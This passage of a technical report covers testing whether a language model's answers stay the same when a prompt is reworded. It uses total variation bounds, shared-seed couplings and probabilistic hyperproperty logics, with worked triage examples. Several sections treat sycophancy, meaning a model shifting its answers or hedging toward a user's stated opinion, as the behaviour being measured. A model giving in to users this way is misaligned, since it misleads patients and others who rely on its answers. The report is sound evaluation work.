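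The distance shrinks when changes cancel among texts with the same answer. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives an extreme example in which different token sequences decode to the same text. Four sequences decode to the texts A, A, B and B. One distribution gives probability one half to each of the first and third sequences, and the other gives one half to each of the second and fourth. The TV is 1 between the token sequences but 0 between the decoded texts.

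The watermark in *SimpleMark*, a more practical case, shifts each next-token distribution by a TV of up to 0.05 to carry a hidden message. Anyone with the key can recover the message from a long enough text, so texts with different messages must have very different distributions. But a small Llama model answered 58 of 198 graduate-level science questions correctly with the watermark and 56 without it. Such counts are noisy (a version that limits KL instead scored 42 with a short message and 61 with a longer one), and individual answers can change while the total stays about the same. The result still suggests that the watermark changed the answers much less than the texts.

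The inequality holds only if the replies to both prompts go through the same map. Testers often use a second language model as a judge to assign the answers. The judge can be random, as long as it sees only the text. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gives a judge the conversation as well as the reply and asks it to label the reply "hedged" or "not_hedged". If the conversation includes the user's opinion, such a judge might label identical replies differently, and the measured distance could exceed the distance between the texts.

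Replies that fit no answer on the list need their own entry, such as "other". Suppose a model refuses to answer either of two prompts 80% of the time. Its remaining replies are half "yes" and half "no" after the first prompt and all "yes" after the second. The TV is 0.10 if refusals are on the list and 0.50 if the tester discards them.

The map should also take the finished text as its input. Some testers save time by cutting a model's reasoning short, appending words such as "Final answer:" and reading what comes next. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) compared this with letting the model continue freely from the same point. Free continuation reached the correct answer 69 percentage points more often than "Final answer:" did, and 57 points more often than the gentler "answer is". By the data-processing inequality, the TV between the free and forced continuations is at least 0.69 for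 the first phrase and 0.57 for the second. A test on forced answers can therefore measure a very different distribution from the one that users get.

### What a coarse map leaves out

A small distance between texts guarantees a small distance between answers, but the reverse is false. Suppose a patient describes chest pain in two ways, and the assistant's replies fall into four groups:

| Reply | First wording | Second wording |
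|---|---|---|
| See a doctor today; call an ambulance if the pain spreads | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| See a doctor today | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Book an appointment | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Stay at home | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A map with the answers "today", "appointment" and "home" gives a TV of 0, even though most patients who used the second wording and were told to come in today did not see the ambulance warning. Including the warning in the answer raises the TV to 0.45.

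Tone can also change while the answer stays the same. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedges in 75.3% of models' wrong answers. Hedging was a weak guide to correctness, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time. A map that records only "right" and "wrong" therefore omits most of the information about hedging. A model could become much more apologetic after a user disagrees and still satisfy the bound, as long as it gave the right answer just as often.

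A tester can add a second map for tone. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a judge that scores hedging from 0 to 4 and is instructed not to count giving in completely ("you're completely right") as hedging. The five scores form a finite list, so every bound in this report's notation also applies to them.

Testing the maps separately can still miss a change in how their values combine. Suppose half of the replies after one prompt are "today" with a warning and half are "home" without one, while after the other prompt half are "home" with a warning and half are "today" without one. Each recommendation and the warning are as frequent as before, but no pair occurs after both prompts, so the TV between the distributions of pairs is 1. The specification should therefore include the pairs in its list. Combining three recommendations with five hedging scores gives 15 answers, and longer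 lists need more samples, so it makes sense to distinguish two replies only if the difference would matter to the patient.

### Embeddings and similarity scores

For an open-ended task, such as summarising a patient's history, it may be impossible to write the list in advance. One alternative is an embedding, a vector that a neural network computes from a text, designed so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Rauba and colleagues sample the same number of responses to each prompt and compare them with a similarity score. They then shuffle the responses between the prompts many times and count how often a shuffle produces a discrepancy at least as large as the original. If the result is not significant, they conclude only that the test found no shift in meaning under the chosen score, because the text distributions may still differ.

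An embedding is also a fixed map, so the data-processing inequality applies to it. But almost every text gets its own vector, so the TV between embeddings is about as large as the TV between texts. Testers avoid this problem by reducing the similarities to a single number, but that number is hard to turn into a tolerance. A fall of 0.03 in average similarity could come from a change of vocabulary, or from one reply in thirty telling a patient to stay at home. An embedding might also place "take the tablets" close to "do not take the tablets".

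A tester can recover a finite list by grouping the vectors into clusters and treating each cluster as an answer, provided the tester fixes the clusters before the test and reads some texts from each. Similarity scores seem most useful for finding changes that nobody thought to list. A finite list is better for the requirement itself, because a hospital can work out what a TV of 0.05 between recommendations would mean for its patients.

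### A prompt's distance from itself

Serving conditions can shift the answer distribution as well as the text distribution. If a tester runs one wording when the server is quiet and the other when it is busy, the measured distance reflects differences in batch size as well as wording. Sending the two prompts' requests in random order keeps these effects from being mixed, but it doesn't show how much the serving conditions matter.

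A test should therefore also report the TV between each prompt's answer distributions under two serving conditions that users will encounter. Suppose two wordings give answer distributions 0.04 apart on one server, and moving the second wording to another server shifts its distribution by 0.03. By the triangle inequality, a patient using the first wording on the first server and a patient using the second wording on the other could face distributions up to 0.07 apart. With a tolerance of 0.05, the model passes when tested on the first server alone but may fail across the hospital.

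Sampling error also makes a prompt seem to differ from itself. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7, two sets of ten answers to the same prompt will show an average TV of about 0.16. Reading token probabilities reduces this error but doesn't remove it, because those readings vary too. Price and colleagues use the term "self-noise floor" for the estimated distance between a system and an independent copy of itself. In one of their tests, two settings that ran the same attention routine appeared to differ when each probability was read only once. As they averaged more readings, the estimated TV for these settings kept falling along with the floor, but for two different routines it settled at a positive value.

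When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked two Llama models whether the patient could manage at home, both models showed a Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.02. Only the larger model's result was significant, because its baseline noise level, measured on an unchanged prompt, was under half that of the smaller model. Without the baseline, the two models would have looked equally sensitive.

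Readers need both the distance and its baseline, because reporting only the difference loses information. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, found that a sycophancy score of this kind depends on the neutral question that supplies the baseline. The models looked mostly resistant to the user's prompting with one wording of that question and balanced with another. As with the paraphrase baseline, a large self-distance does not justify raising the tolerance. If the self-distance alone exceeds the tolerance, the hospital has to fix its serving software before a test of rewordings can pass.

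## Can shared random numbers restore a run-by-run comparison?

If two runs of a sampled model use the same random numbers, the same prompt gives the same answer both times, apart from rounding differences on the server. A tester can then go back to comparing the answers to two paired prompts run by run. This works very well for short answers, but for long texts it often stops working once the two texts differ by a single token.

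### The smallest possible disagreement

A coupling of two distributions P and Q is a way of drawing a pair of answers (X, Y) so that, on their own, X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q. X and Y may depend on each other in any way. Drawing X and Y independently is one coupling. For the two wordings of the triage question, with P = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and Q = (0.50, 0.35, 0.15), independent answers agree with probability 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.42, so they disagree with probability 0.58.

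Other couplings disagree much less often, but none can go below the total variation distance. As with whole texts, an event E can be true of X and false of Y only if the two differ, so

P(E) − Q(E) ≤ Pr[X in E and Y not in E] ≤ Pr[X ≠ Y]

This holds for every event, including the one with the largest gap, and that gap is TV.

To reach the limit, we make the answers agree as often as the distributions allow. Both can equal "today" with probability at most 0.50, the smaller of its two probabilities. The corresponding limits are 0.30 for "appointment" and 0.10 for "home", for a total of 0.90. P then has 0.10 of "today" left over, and Q has 0.05 each of "appointment" and "home", so we pair those:

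| | Second: today | Second: appointment | Second: home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: today | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| First: appointment | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| First: home | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1 |

The totals match P and Q, and the answers disagree with probability 0.10, which equals TV. The same construction works for any two distributions, because the smaller probabilities add up to 1 − TV. TV is therefore the smallest probability of disagreement any coupling can achieve.

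*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) describes a simple way to draw such pairs. The method draws X from P and uses the same value for Y with probability min(1, Q(X)/P(X)). Otherwise, it draws Y from the part of Q that exceeds P, rescaled to sum to 1. Language-model software already does this in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens and a large model checks several of them at once. But the second draw needs both distributions, and a tester who has both can compute TV directly. A practical test needs a coupling in which each run uses only its own prompt and the shared random numbers.

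### Two ways to share a seed

Inverse-transform sampling lays the answers end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability. It draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and returns the answer whose segment contains U. To couple two prompts, we use the same U for both. If the answers are ordered "today", "appointment", "home", the segments end at 0.60, 0.90 and 1 for the first wording and at 0.50, 0.85 and 1 for the second. The two wordings give different answers when U falls between 0.50 and 0.60 or between 0.85 and 0.90, which happens 15% of the time. Putting "appointment" first and "today" second reduces this to 10%, the minimum possible.

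The order matters because changing the length of one segment moves all the segments after it. Suppose one prompt gives probability 0.1 to each of tokens 1 to 10, and another gives 0.1 to each of tokens 2 to 11. The TV is only 0.1, but the two runs never agree, because every value of U selects a token one place later under the second prompt. A vocabulary has many thousands of tokens in a mostly arbitrary order, so this weakness could matter in practice.

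The Gumbel-max trick gives every answer i its own random number uᵢ between 0 and 1, and returns the answer with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ. Programmers usually write this as adding noise from the Gumbel distribution to each log-probability and returning the answer with the highest total. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most modern serving programs, including vLLM, already sample this way because it is efficient on GPUs.

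Each −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ behaves like the waiting time of an alarm that goes off at rate pᵢ, and the first alarm is answer i's with probability pᵢ. If two prompts share the numbers uᵢ, an answer with an early alarm under one prompt tends to have an early alarm under the other. Daliri and colleagues use this to work out how often the runs agree. Both return i when −ln(uᵢ) is smaller than −ln(uⱼ)/mⱼ for every other answer j, where mⱼ is the larger of pⱼ/pᵢ and qⱼ/qᵢ. The alarm for i now has rate 1 and each of the others has rate mⱼ, so i comes first with probability 1 divided by the sum of all the rates:

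Pr[both return i] = 1 / Σⱼ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, qⱼ/qᵢ)

For the triage question, this is 1/(1 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.5 for "today", 1/(2 + 1 + 0.429) ≈ 0.292 for "appointment" and 1/(6 + 3 + 1) = 0.1 for "home". The runs agree with probability 0.892 and disagree with probability 0.108, just above the optimal 0.10.

In general, Gumbel runs agree at least as often as the sum of the smaller probabilities divided by the sum of the larger ones, which is (1 − TV)/(1 + TV). This means that

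Pr[disagree] ≤ 2TV/(1 + TV)

The example with shifted tokens reaches this limit: its Gumbel runs disagree 18% of the time.

No other method can guarantee less disagreement if each run uses only its own prompt and the shared numbers. Bavarian and colleagues proved this in 2020, and Daliri and colleagues give a shorter proof. For example, suppose the possible answers to three prompts are A or B, A or C, and B or C, each with probability one half. Any two of these prompts have a TV of 0.5. Each answer is impossible for one of the prompts, so the three runs can never all return the same answer, and at most one pair can agree at a time. At least one pair must therefore disagree at least two thirds of the time, which matches the bound of 2 × 0.5/1.5.

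Coupled runs seem to agree more often on real next-token distributions than in the worst case. Daliri and colleagues compared Gemma models with 27 billion and 2 billion parameters at 32 positions for each query, drawing 20,000 coupled pairs at each position. In many cases, runs that shared Gumbel noise agreed nearly as often as they would under the optimal coupling.

### What paired runs can certify

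Under any coupling, the probability that the two answers differ is at least TV, so if they rarely differ, TV must also be low. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs, with a new shared seed for each pair, and the answers differ in 20 of them. With 95% confidence, the true disagreement rate is below 0.03, so TV is too, and the prompts meet a tolerance of 0.05. The tester estimates only one proportion, however many possible answers there are. Counting disagreements between independent runs could not show that the prompts meet this tolerance, because the answers would differ 54% of the time even if both prompts had distribution P.

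When each answer is a single token, rearranging the bound above shows that a Gumbel disagreement rate of D also implies a TV of at least D/(2 − D). For the triage question, a tester who knew only the rate of 0.108 could conclude that TV lies between 0.057 and 0.108.

With two possible answers, both ways of sharing a seed are optimal, so the rate at which the runs disagree equals the difference between their "yes" probabilities. For the Fisher prompts, the runs disagree 7.8% of the time, compared with 17% for independent runs.

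Sharing seeds also makes it cheaper to estimate the gap itself. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, apply this to two models answering the same question, but the mathematics is the same for two prompts. They score each answer 1 or 0 and average the differences between paired scores. The average comes out the same with or without shared seeds, but its variance changes:

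variance with independent seeds = variance with shared seeds + 2 × covariance of the paired scores

If the models tend to be right on the same seeds, the covariance is positive and the tester needs fewer samples. Sharing seeds helps more when the two distributions are closer. For the Fisher prompts, the variance of one paired difference falls from 0.162 to 0.072, so the tester needs 56% fewer samples. For "yes" probabilities of 0.70 and 0.72, the variance falls from 0.412 to 0.020, so the tester needs 95% fewer.

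In experiments, sharing seeds saved more samples when the models were more alike. Corvelo Benz and colleagues gave Llama models multiple-choice questions in computer science, with ten seeds per question and a single letter as the answer. To estimate the difference in accuracy between the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models to within about 0.034, they needed 40% fewer samples with shared seeds. The saving reached 75% for models that were more alike. On programming problems, where the answer is a whole program, shared seeds still helped in comparing a model with its slightly compressed copy, but not in comparing very different models.

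These savings do not always matter in practice. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that a tester who can read the probabilities of two single-token answers can compute the difference exactly, without sampling. Paired runs should be most useful when a tester can set the seed but cannot see the probabilities, or when the answer takes a few tokens.

### Which patients did the rewording affect?

It is tempting to read a coupled pair as one patient's story: this patient was told to come in today, and with the other wording would have been told to stay at home. But the answer distributions do not determine how often that happens. It depends on the coupling:

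| Coupling | Answers differ | "Today" becomes "home" |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Inverse transform, "today" first | 0.15 | 0 |
| Inverse transform, "appointment" first | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.108 | 0.042 |

All four couplings have the same two answer distributions, so in each the second wording sends 5 percentage points more patients home. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that such "what if" answers require an assumption about how the sampler works. They choose Gumbel noise partly because decision researchers have long used it.

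That choice favours the answer the model actually gave. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) observes that Gumbel noise always raises the observed token's probability in the alternative run. For example, a patient whom the model sends home under the first wording is certain to be sent home under the second, although the model sends only 15% of all patients home under the second wording. The bound on TV still holds, but a tester should not present individual changed answers as facts about the model alone.

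Rankings based on wins can depend on the coupling too. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better of two models' replies to each of 500 questions. With independent seeds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 8-bit compressed copy tied for first, but with shared seeds the original ranked first alone. They suspect that some advantages in existing rankings come from sampling luck. A tolerance on TV avoids this problem because TV depends only on the two distributions.

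Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use shared noise to look for bias. They had a Llama model invent census records, changed each person's sex, and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. After the change, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The median incomes of the original men and women were identical, so comparing the two groups would have missed this. I think keeping the earlier part of the record fixed was the main reason the method revealed the difference. Resampling both versions with independent noise would give the same average difference in income but require more samples.

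### After the first different token

Once two coupled texts differ, the same random numbers act on different contexts, and the texts can diverge further. Chatzi and colleagues had a Llama model write a story about a sea captain called Lyra, who loses everything in her search for treasure. They then renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same random numbers. The next sentence was identical, but the plots soon diverged, and Maeve ended up happily reunited with a lost love. By contrast, deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the captain's ship changed only the last few words.

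Shared noise still helps keep continuations close to the originals. Across 4,000 texts in which Chatzi and colleagues replaced one token, the continuations stayed closer with shared noise than with new noise. But a small edit to a model can also change its output on unrelated text. Ravfogel and colleagues edited a model so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences. Even in passages of at most 25 tokens, the edit distance from the original was 10 to 15% of the length.

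We therefore can't infer the TV from a high disagreement rate between texts. In the earlier example of 500 two-way choices, the TV between whole texts is about 0.04, yet 63% of text pairs differ even when every token is coupled optimally. The theorem guarantees a coupling under which only about 4% of pairs differ, but that coupling has to match whole texts rather than individual tokens.

The same problem can affect the final answers. Suppose a model reasons at length before answering and answers "yes" with probability 0.7 after either prompt. If the two lines of reasoning diverge early, the answers may be nearly independent and disagree about 42% of the time, although the TV between the answer distributions is 0. The disagreement rate is still a valid upper bound on TV, but 0.42 is too high to certify any useful tolerance.

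Using the same seed may not give matching tokens the same noise. Chatzi and colleagues point out that in their setting it doesn't when the two inputs have different numbers of tokens, so their program saves the random generator's state at every position and reuses it. This keeps the positions aligned, but it doesn't help if one reply contains an extra word. Every later token then gets the noise that its neighbour had in the other reply, even if the wording is otherwise identical.

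### Comparing choices on the same text

Karvonen and colleagues avoid this drift when they check whether a company is serving the model it advertises. They feed the company's finished text to a trusted copy of the model and use the company's seed to compute which token that copy would have chosen at each position. Both models have the same preceding text at each position, so one mismatch does not affect the positions after it.

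When the company is honest, over 98% of the tokens match. The rest differ because of rounding, so the checker also measures how far the company's token scores below the trusted copy's preferred token after the noise is added. Rounding usually produces small gaps, and a different model tends to produce larger ones. Within 300 tokens, this test distinguishes a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. A change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was harder to detect on a larger Qwen model when the checker had to allow for two types of GPU.

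A tester could do the same with paired prompts, by taking a reply to the first wording and computing the choices the model would have made after the second. This shows where the prompts lead to different choices, and a mismatch in the recommendation matters more than one in the greeting. But it doesn't certify whole texts any better, since a coupled pair is identical only if every token matches. If 98% of tokens matched and mismatches were independent, only about four in 100,000 texts of 500 tokens would be identical.

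### Proofs by coupling

Couplings can also prove, without any sampling, that a program's output distribution is invariant. In 2009 Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin introduced pRHL (probabilistic relational Hoare logic) for proofs in cryptography. Its statements have the form "if the inputs to two programs, or to two runs of one program, are related in one way, their outputs are related in another." *Relational reasoning via probabilistic coupling* (2015) explains that the outputs are related in this sense exactly when they have a coupling in which every possible pair satisfies the relation. If the relation is equality, the coupled outputs never differ, so TV is 0. EasyCrypt, a proof assistant that implements pRHL, can check such proofs.

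Suppose a program deletes the user's stated opinion from a question before passing it to a language model. Two prompts that differ only in the opinion then become the same text. If we couple the two calls to the model by giving them the same random numbers, their outputs are equal. This holds for any model whose output depends only on the text and the random numbers it receives.

If the deletion step is random and misses the opinion 2% of the time, the outputs are no longer always equal, so we need to bound how often they differ. A pRHL proof shows only that a coupling exists. *Coupling Proofs are Probabilistic Product Programs* (2016) extends pRHL so that the proof also builds a single program that simulates both runs together. Standard verification tools can then analyse that program. Here they could show that its two outputs differ at most 2% of the time, which would prove that the TV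 is at most 0.02.

*Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) describes the rules of pRHL as ways of combining couplings, so a proof can follow the program step by step. This method suits the ordinary code around a language model. It seems much less promising for the model itself, because the model's response to a user's opinion depends on billions of learned weights rather than an identifiable deletion step.

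## How do probabilistic hyperproperty logics state the bound?

A bound on the distance between two answer distributions is a requirement on many runs together, so no single run can satisfy or violate it. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. Since 2018 they have designed several logics for probabilistic hyperproperties, mostly for computer security. A formula in one of these logics specifies which runs to compare, which probabilities to calculate, and how close those probabilities must be. If the system is small enough, a program can decide whether the formula is true.

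### Secrets and stated opinions

A trace is the sequence of states that a system passes through in one run. Many requirements can be checked one trace at a time. For example, a single bad trace violates the requirement that a reply never names a drug that doesn't exist. A limit on the average response time has to be checked against the whole set of traces, because one slow reply is compatible with a good average. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for such requirements in 2008. They defined a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its traces is one of those sets. The probabilistic versions also take into account how likely the traces are.

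The best-known hyperproperties come from security. Noninterference requires that a secret input have no effect on what an ordinary user can observe. For programs that make random choices, probabilistic noninterference requires every value of the secret to give the same distribution of public outputs.

*HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) illustrates this with a program that has two threads. One counts a secret number h down to zero and then sets a public variable to 2. The other sets the variable to 1. At each step the program picks one of the unfinished threads at random, and the later assignment overwrites the earlier one, so the variable ends at 1 only if the counting thread finishes first. With h = 0, the counting thread needs two steps, a test and the assignment, so the variable ends at 1 with probability 1/4. Each unit of h adds two steps, so with h = 5 the probability is 1/4,096.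 Both outputs are possible for every h, but anyone who can run the program repeatedly learns something about h from how often each output occurs.

If we replace the secret with the user's stated opinion and the public output with the answer, probabilistic noninterference becomes invariance with a tolerance of zero. The condition on the distributions is the same, although the purposes differ, since a hospital doesn't usually care whether someone can guess a patient's wording from the advice. Security researchers also need a tolerance. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026) point out in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* that even a password checker violates strict noninterference, because it reveals whether a guess was right.

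### Text generation as a Markov chain

Most of these logics describe a system as a discrete-time Markov chain, which has a finite set of states, transition probabilities between them, and labels on them. For a language model, each state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. Each transition adds one token, with the probability the sampler gives that token. Once the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit, the chain stays in its current state. We label each finished text with its answer, and we label the starting states for the two wordings "first" and "second".

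In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. Sampling from a language model meets this condition because the state contains the whole text so far. On a shared server, the condition holds only approximately because the batch size also affects the probabilities.

Suppose the triage assistant's replies have just two tokens. The first is "Please" or "You", and the second settles the answer:

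| Opening | Probability, first wording | Probability, second wording | Then "today" | Then "appointment" | Then "home" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| You | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The rewording changes only how often each opening appears. For the first wording, the probability of "today" is 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.60. Similar sums give the rest of the familiar answer distributions, P = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and Q = (0.50, 0.35, 0.15). The chain has nine states for each prompt: the start, two openings and six finished texts, one with probability zero.

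### HyperPCTL: comparing starting states

PCTL, an older logic for Markov chains, can express requirements such as "from this state, the probability of ever reaching a state labelled 'home' is at most 0.1", but it cannot compare the probabilities from two different states. HyperPCTL adds variables that stand for starting states, with the quantifiers ∀s ("for every state s") and ∃s ("for some state s"). Every label refers to one of these variables, so home(s) is true when the run that started in s is currently at a state labelled "home".

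Formulas about runs use ○ for "at the next step", ◇ for "eventually" and U for "until", which can have a limit on the number of steps. The operator ℙ gives the probability that such a formula holds, and HyperPCTL can add, subtract, multiply and compare these probabilities. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour define the meaning of a formula with n state variables by self-composition, in which n independent copies of the chain run side by side and ℙ is a probability over their joint runs.

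A limit on how much likelier "home" may be after the first wording than after the second is then

∀s ∀s′. (first(s) ∧ second(s′)) ⇒ ℙ(◇home(s)) − ℙ(◇home(s′)) ≤ ε

The quantifiers range over all states of the chain, including half-finished replies, and the condition before the arrow selects the two starting states.

HyperPCTL can also state a ratio bound. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour give the example of a survey about an embarrassing activity. Each participant tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, a second toss decides the answer. People who did the activity answer "yes" with probability 3/4 and the others with probability 1/4, so neither answer is more than three times as likely for one group as for the other. The formula requires the probability of each answer from one starting state to be at most three times its probability from the other.

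They also give a step-by-step version of noninterference. If two runs start out looking alike, then at every step they must have the same probability of showing a public label next. This is too strong for text. In the two-token example, even the first wording fails when compared with itself, because two independent runs open differently half of the time, and then one has a 0.80 probability of ending in "today" and the other 0.40. A specification for a language model should therefore compare the probabilities of finished answers, as the formula above does.

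### One inequality for each event

Total variation distance is the largest gap over all events, so a bound on it needs an inequality for each event. Three answers form eight sets. The empty set and the full set have the same probability under both prompts, which leaves six:

| Event E | First wording | Second wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Appointment | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
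| Home | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Appointment or home | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Today or home | 0.70 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Today or appointment | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 |

The full specification in HyperPCTL is

∀s ∀s′. (first(s) ∧ second(s′)) ⇒ [ℙ(◇E(s)) − ℙ(◇E(s′)) ≤ ε for all six events E]

where the part in brackets stands for six inequalities joined by "and".

The last three rows repeat the first three with the signs reversed, because "appointment or home" is everything except "today". With three answers, it is therefore enough to limit the change in each single answer's probability, provided the limit applies to both rises and falls. A limit of 0.05 on rises alone would allow the 0.10 fall in "today" after the rewording, because "appointment" and "home" each rise by only 0.05.

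With four answers, limits on single answers are weaker than a TV bound even if they apply in both directions. Suppose the hospital splits "today" into two answers:

| Answer | First wording | Second wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Doctor today | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Appointment | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| Home | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |

No answer's probability changes by more than 0.05, but the TV is 0.10. The pair would fail a per-answer tolerance of 0.05 before the split and pass it afterwards, although the assistant has not changed. In general, if the probability of each of k answers changes by at most ε, the TV can still be as large as ⌊k/2⌋ε. For the 15 combinations of recommendation and hedging score, the TV can be seven times the intended tolerance.

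Strict noninterference does not have this problem, because if every single answer has the same probability under both prompts, so does every event. The problem arises only when someone replaces equality with a tolerance, so it is easy to overlook when adapting a formula from the security literature.

The number of inequalities grows quickly, from 14 for four answers to 32,766 for fifteen. TV is also half the sum of the absolute differences, which fits on one line for any number of answers. But HyperPCTL has no absolute value, so the formula must list every combination of signs, which is just as long.

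### HyperPCTL*: random paths and arithmetic

*Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Wang, Nalluri et al., 2019) replaces the state variables with variables for random paths. In its logic, HyperPCTL*, ℙ^π(…) is the probability that a random path π satisfies a formula, and ℙ^(π,π′)(…) is the probability that an independently drawn pair of paths does. Formulas can apply any elementary function to these probabilities, including square roots and logarithms. HyperPCTL* can therefore express a TV bound as a sum, since |x| is the square root of x², and can also express a KL bound.

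To state invariance, we need a separate probability for each prompt, rather than one probability over pairs of paths. The probability over pairs, ℙ^(π,π′)("the two answers differ"), is how often two independent runs disagree, which can be high even when both use the same prompt.

By default, all paths in HyperPCTL* begin at the same initial state, so the chain needs an extra first step that picks a prompt at random. We then have to condition on the prompt. For each answer a, let

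p(a) = ℙ^π(○first(π) ∧ ◇a(π)) / ℙ^π′(○first(π′))

and let q(a) be the same ratio with "second" in place of "first". The specification is

|p(today) − q(today)| + |p(appointment) − q(appointment)| + |p(home) − q(home)| ≤ 2ε

Wang and colleagues use such ratios to define probabilistic causes, but their formula for noninterference uses an implication instead. Adapted to prompts, it would compare ℙ^π(○first(π) ⇒ ◇today(π)) with the same expression for the second wording. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so every run that starts from another prompt satisfies it. If the chain picks the first wording with probability w, the first expression equals 1 − w + w × p(today).

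In their example the secret is 0 or 1 with probability one half each, so the comparison still detects any difference but halves its size. For the triage pair, the two expressions are 0.80 and 0.75, so a real gap of 0.10 appears as 0.05. With 100 equally likely prompts, the same gap would appear as 0.001, and no pair could fail a tolerance of 0.05. Unequal weights can make equal probabilities appear different. If the chain picks one prompt with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and both lead to "today" with probability 0.60, the expressions are 0.64 and 0.96. HyperPCTL avoids these errors because its quantifiers choose the starting state directly.

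Unlike HyperPCTL, HyperPCTL* can also place one "eventually" inside another within a single probability, as in "the reply gives a warning and later recommends staying at home". This matters less for text than for most systems, because each finished state contains the whole reply and we can label the state with anything that happened in it.

*Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2019) presents a related logic, HyperPSTL, designed for physical systems such as engine controllers. It compares random signals that vary continuously in time. Text comes in discrete tokens, so HyperPSTL is of little use here.

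### QHL: a number instead of a verdict

In August 2026 Ahmadian and Torfah introduced Quantitative Hyper-Logic (QHL). Its formulas evaluate to numbers, which the tester compares with a limit. 𝔼π averages over random traces, and MAXπ and MINπ take the largest and smallest values over all traces with positive probability. A condition attached to a variable restricts the traces that the variable ranges over, and 𝔼 then averages over the conditional distribution. QHL can add and subtract the values these operators produce and take absolute values.

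Let today(π) be 1 if the answer in trace π is "today" and 0 otherwise, and define the other two answers likewise. The triage specification requires that

|𝔼π~first. today(π) − 𝔼π′~second. today(π′)| + |𝔼π~first. appointment(π) − 𝔼π′~second. appointment(π′)| + |𝔼π~first. home(π) − 𝔼π′~second. home(π′)|

is at most 2ε. For our pair it is 0.20. QHL can handle ratio bounds as well, because the function inside an average may be 3 × home(π). KL is out of reach, since QHL has no logarithm or product of two averages.

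One of Ahmadian and Torfah's security formulas gives a shorter way to bound TV. It measures how well an attacker can guess a secret after seeing a program's output:

𝔼π₀ MAXπ₁ 𝔼π₂~same answer as π₀. guess(π₁, π₂)

π₀ supplies the answer the attacker sees, and π₁ supplies the guess. The last average is the probability that the guess is right, given that answer. If the secret is which of two equally likely wordings the patient used, the formula's value is the best guesser's success rate, (1 + TV)/2. TV is therefore at most ε exactly when this one formula is at most (1 + ε)/2, however many answers there are.

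Their formula for probabilistic noninterference has a serious flaw. In our terms, π₁ and π₂ are two traces with the same question but possibly different user opinions, and the formula is

MAXπ₁ MAXπ₂~same question. |𝔼π₁′~same question. same(π₁, π₁′) − 𝔼π₂′~same question. same(π₂, π₂′)|

where same(π, π′) is 1 if the two traces have the same answer. The averages are conditional on the question but not on the opinion, so both use the same overall answer distribution, pooled over all opinions. All the formula can measure is how much more common one answer is than another in that pooled distribution.

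Suppose half of users say they believe a claim and half say they don't. A model that always repeats the user's opinion is as sycophantic as possible, but it answers "yes" half of the time overall and "no" the other half, so it gets a perfect score of 0. A model that ignores the opinion and answers "yes" with probability 0.7 has the same output distribution for both groups, but it scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A score of zero therefore neither implies equal distributions nor follows from them.

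Conditioning each average on the opinion would not be enough, because π₁ and π₂ can still have different answers, and the second model would still score 0.4. The formula has to compare the probability of the same answer under both opinions. Ahmadian and Torfah make this kind of comparison in an appendix, for a program with ten threads and a secret bit. They estimate that the probability of one fixed output differs by about 0.11 between the two values of the secret.

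A specification in these logics is precise, but it can still express the wrong requirement. Before using one, I think its writer should try it on a few invented models, such as one that ignores the user and one that always agrees.

### When the user chooses what to type next

A Markov chain needs a probability for every step, but in a longer conversation the user decides what to type, and we may want the bound to hold whatever the user does. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices without fixed probabilities. A scheduler is a rule for making those choices, which can be random and can depend on everything that has happened so far. Once we fix a scheduler, the MDP becomes a Markov chain. For a shared server, the scheduler could also choose the batch size.

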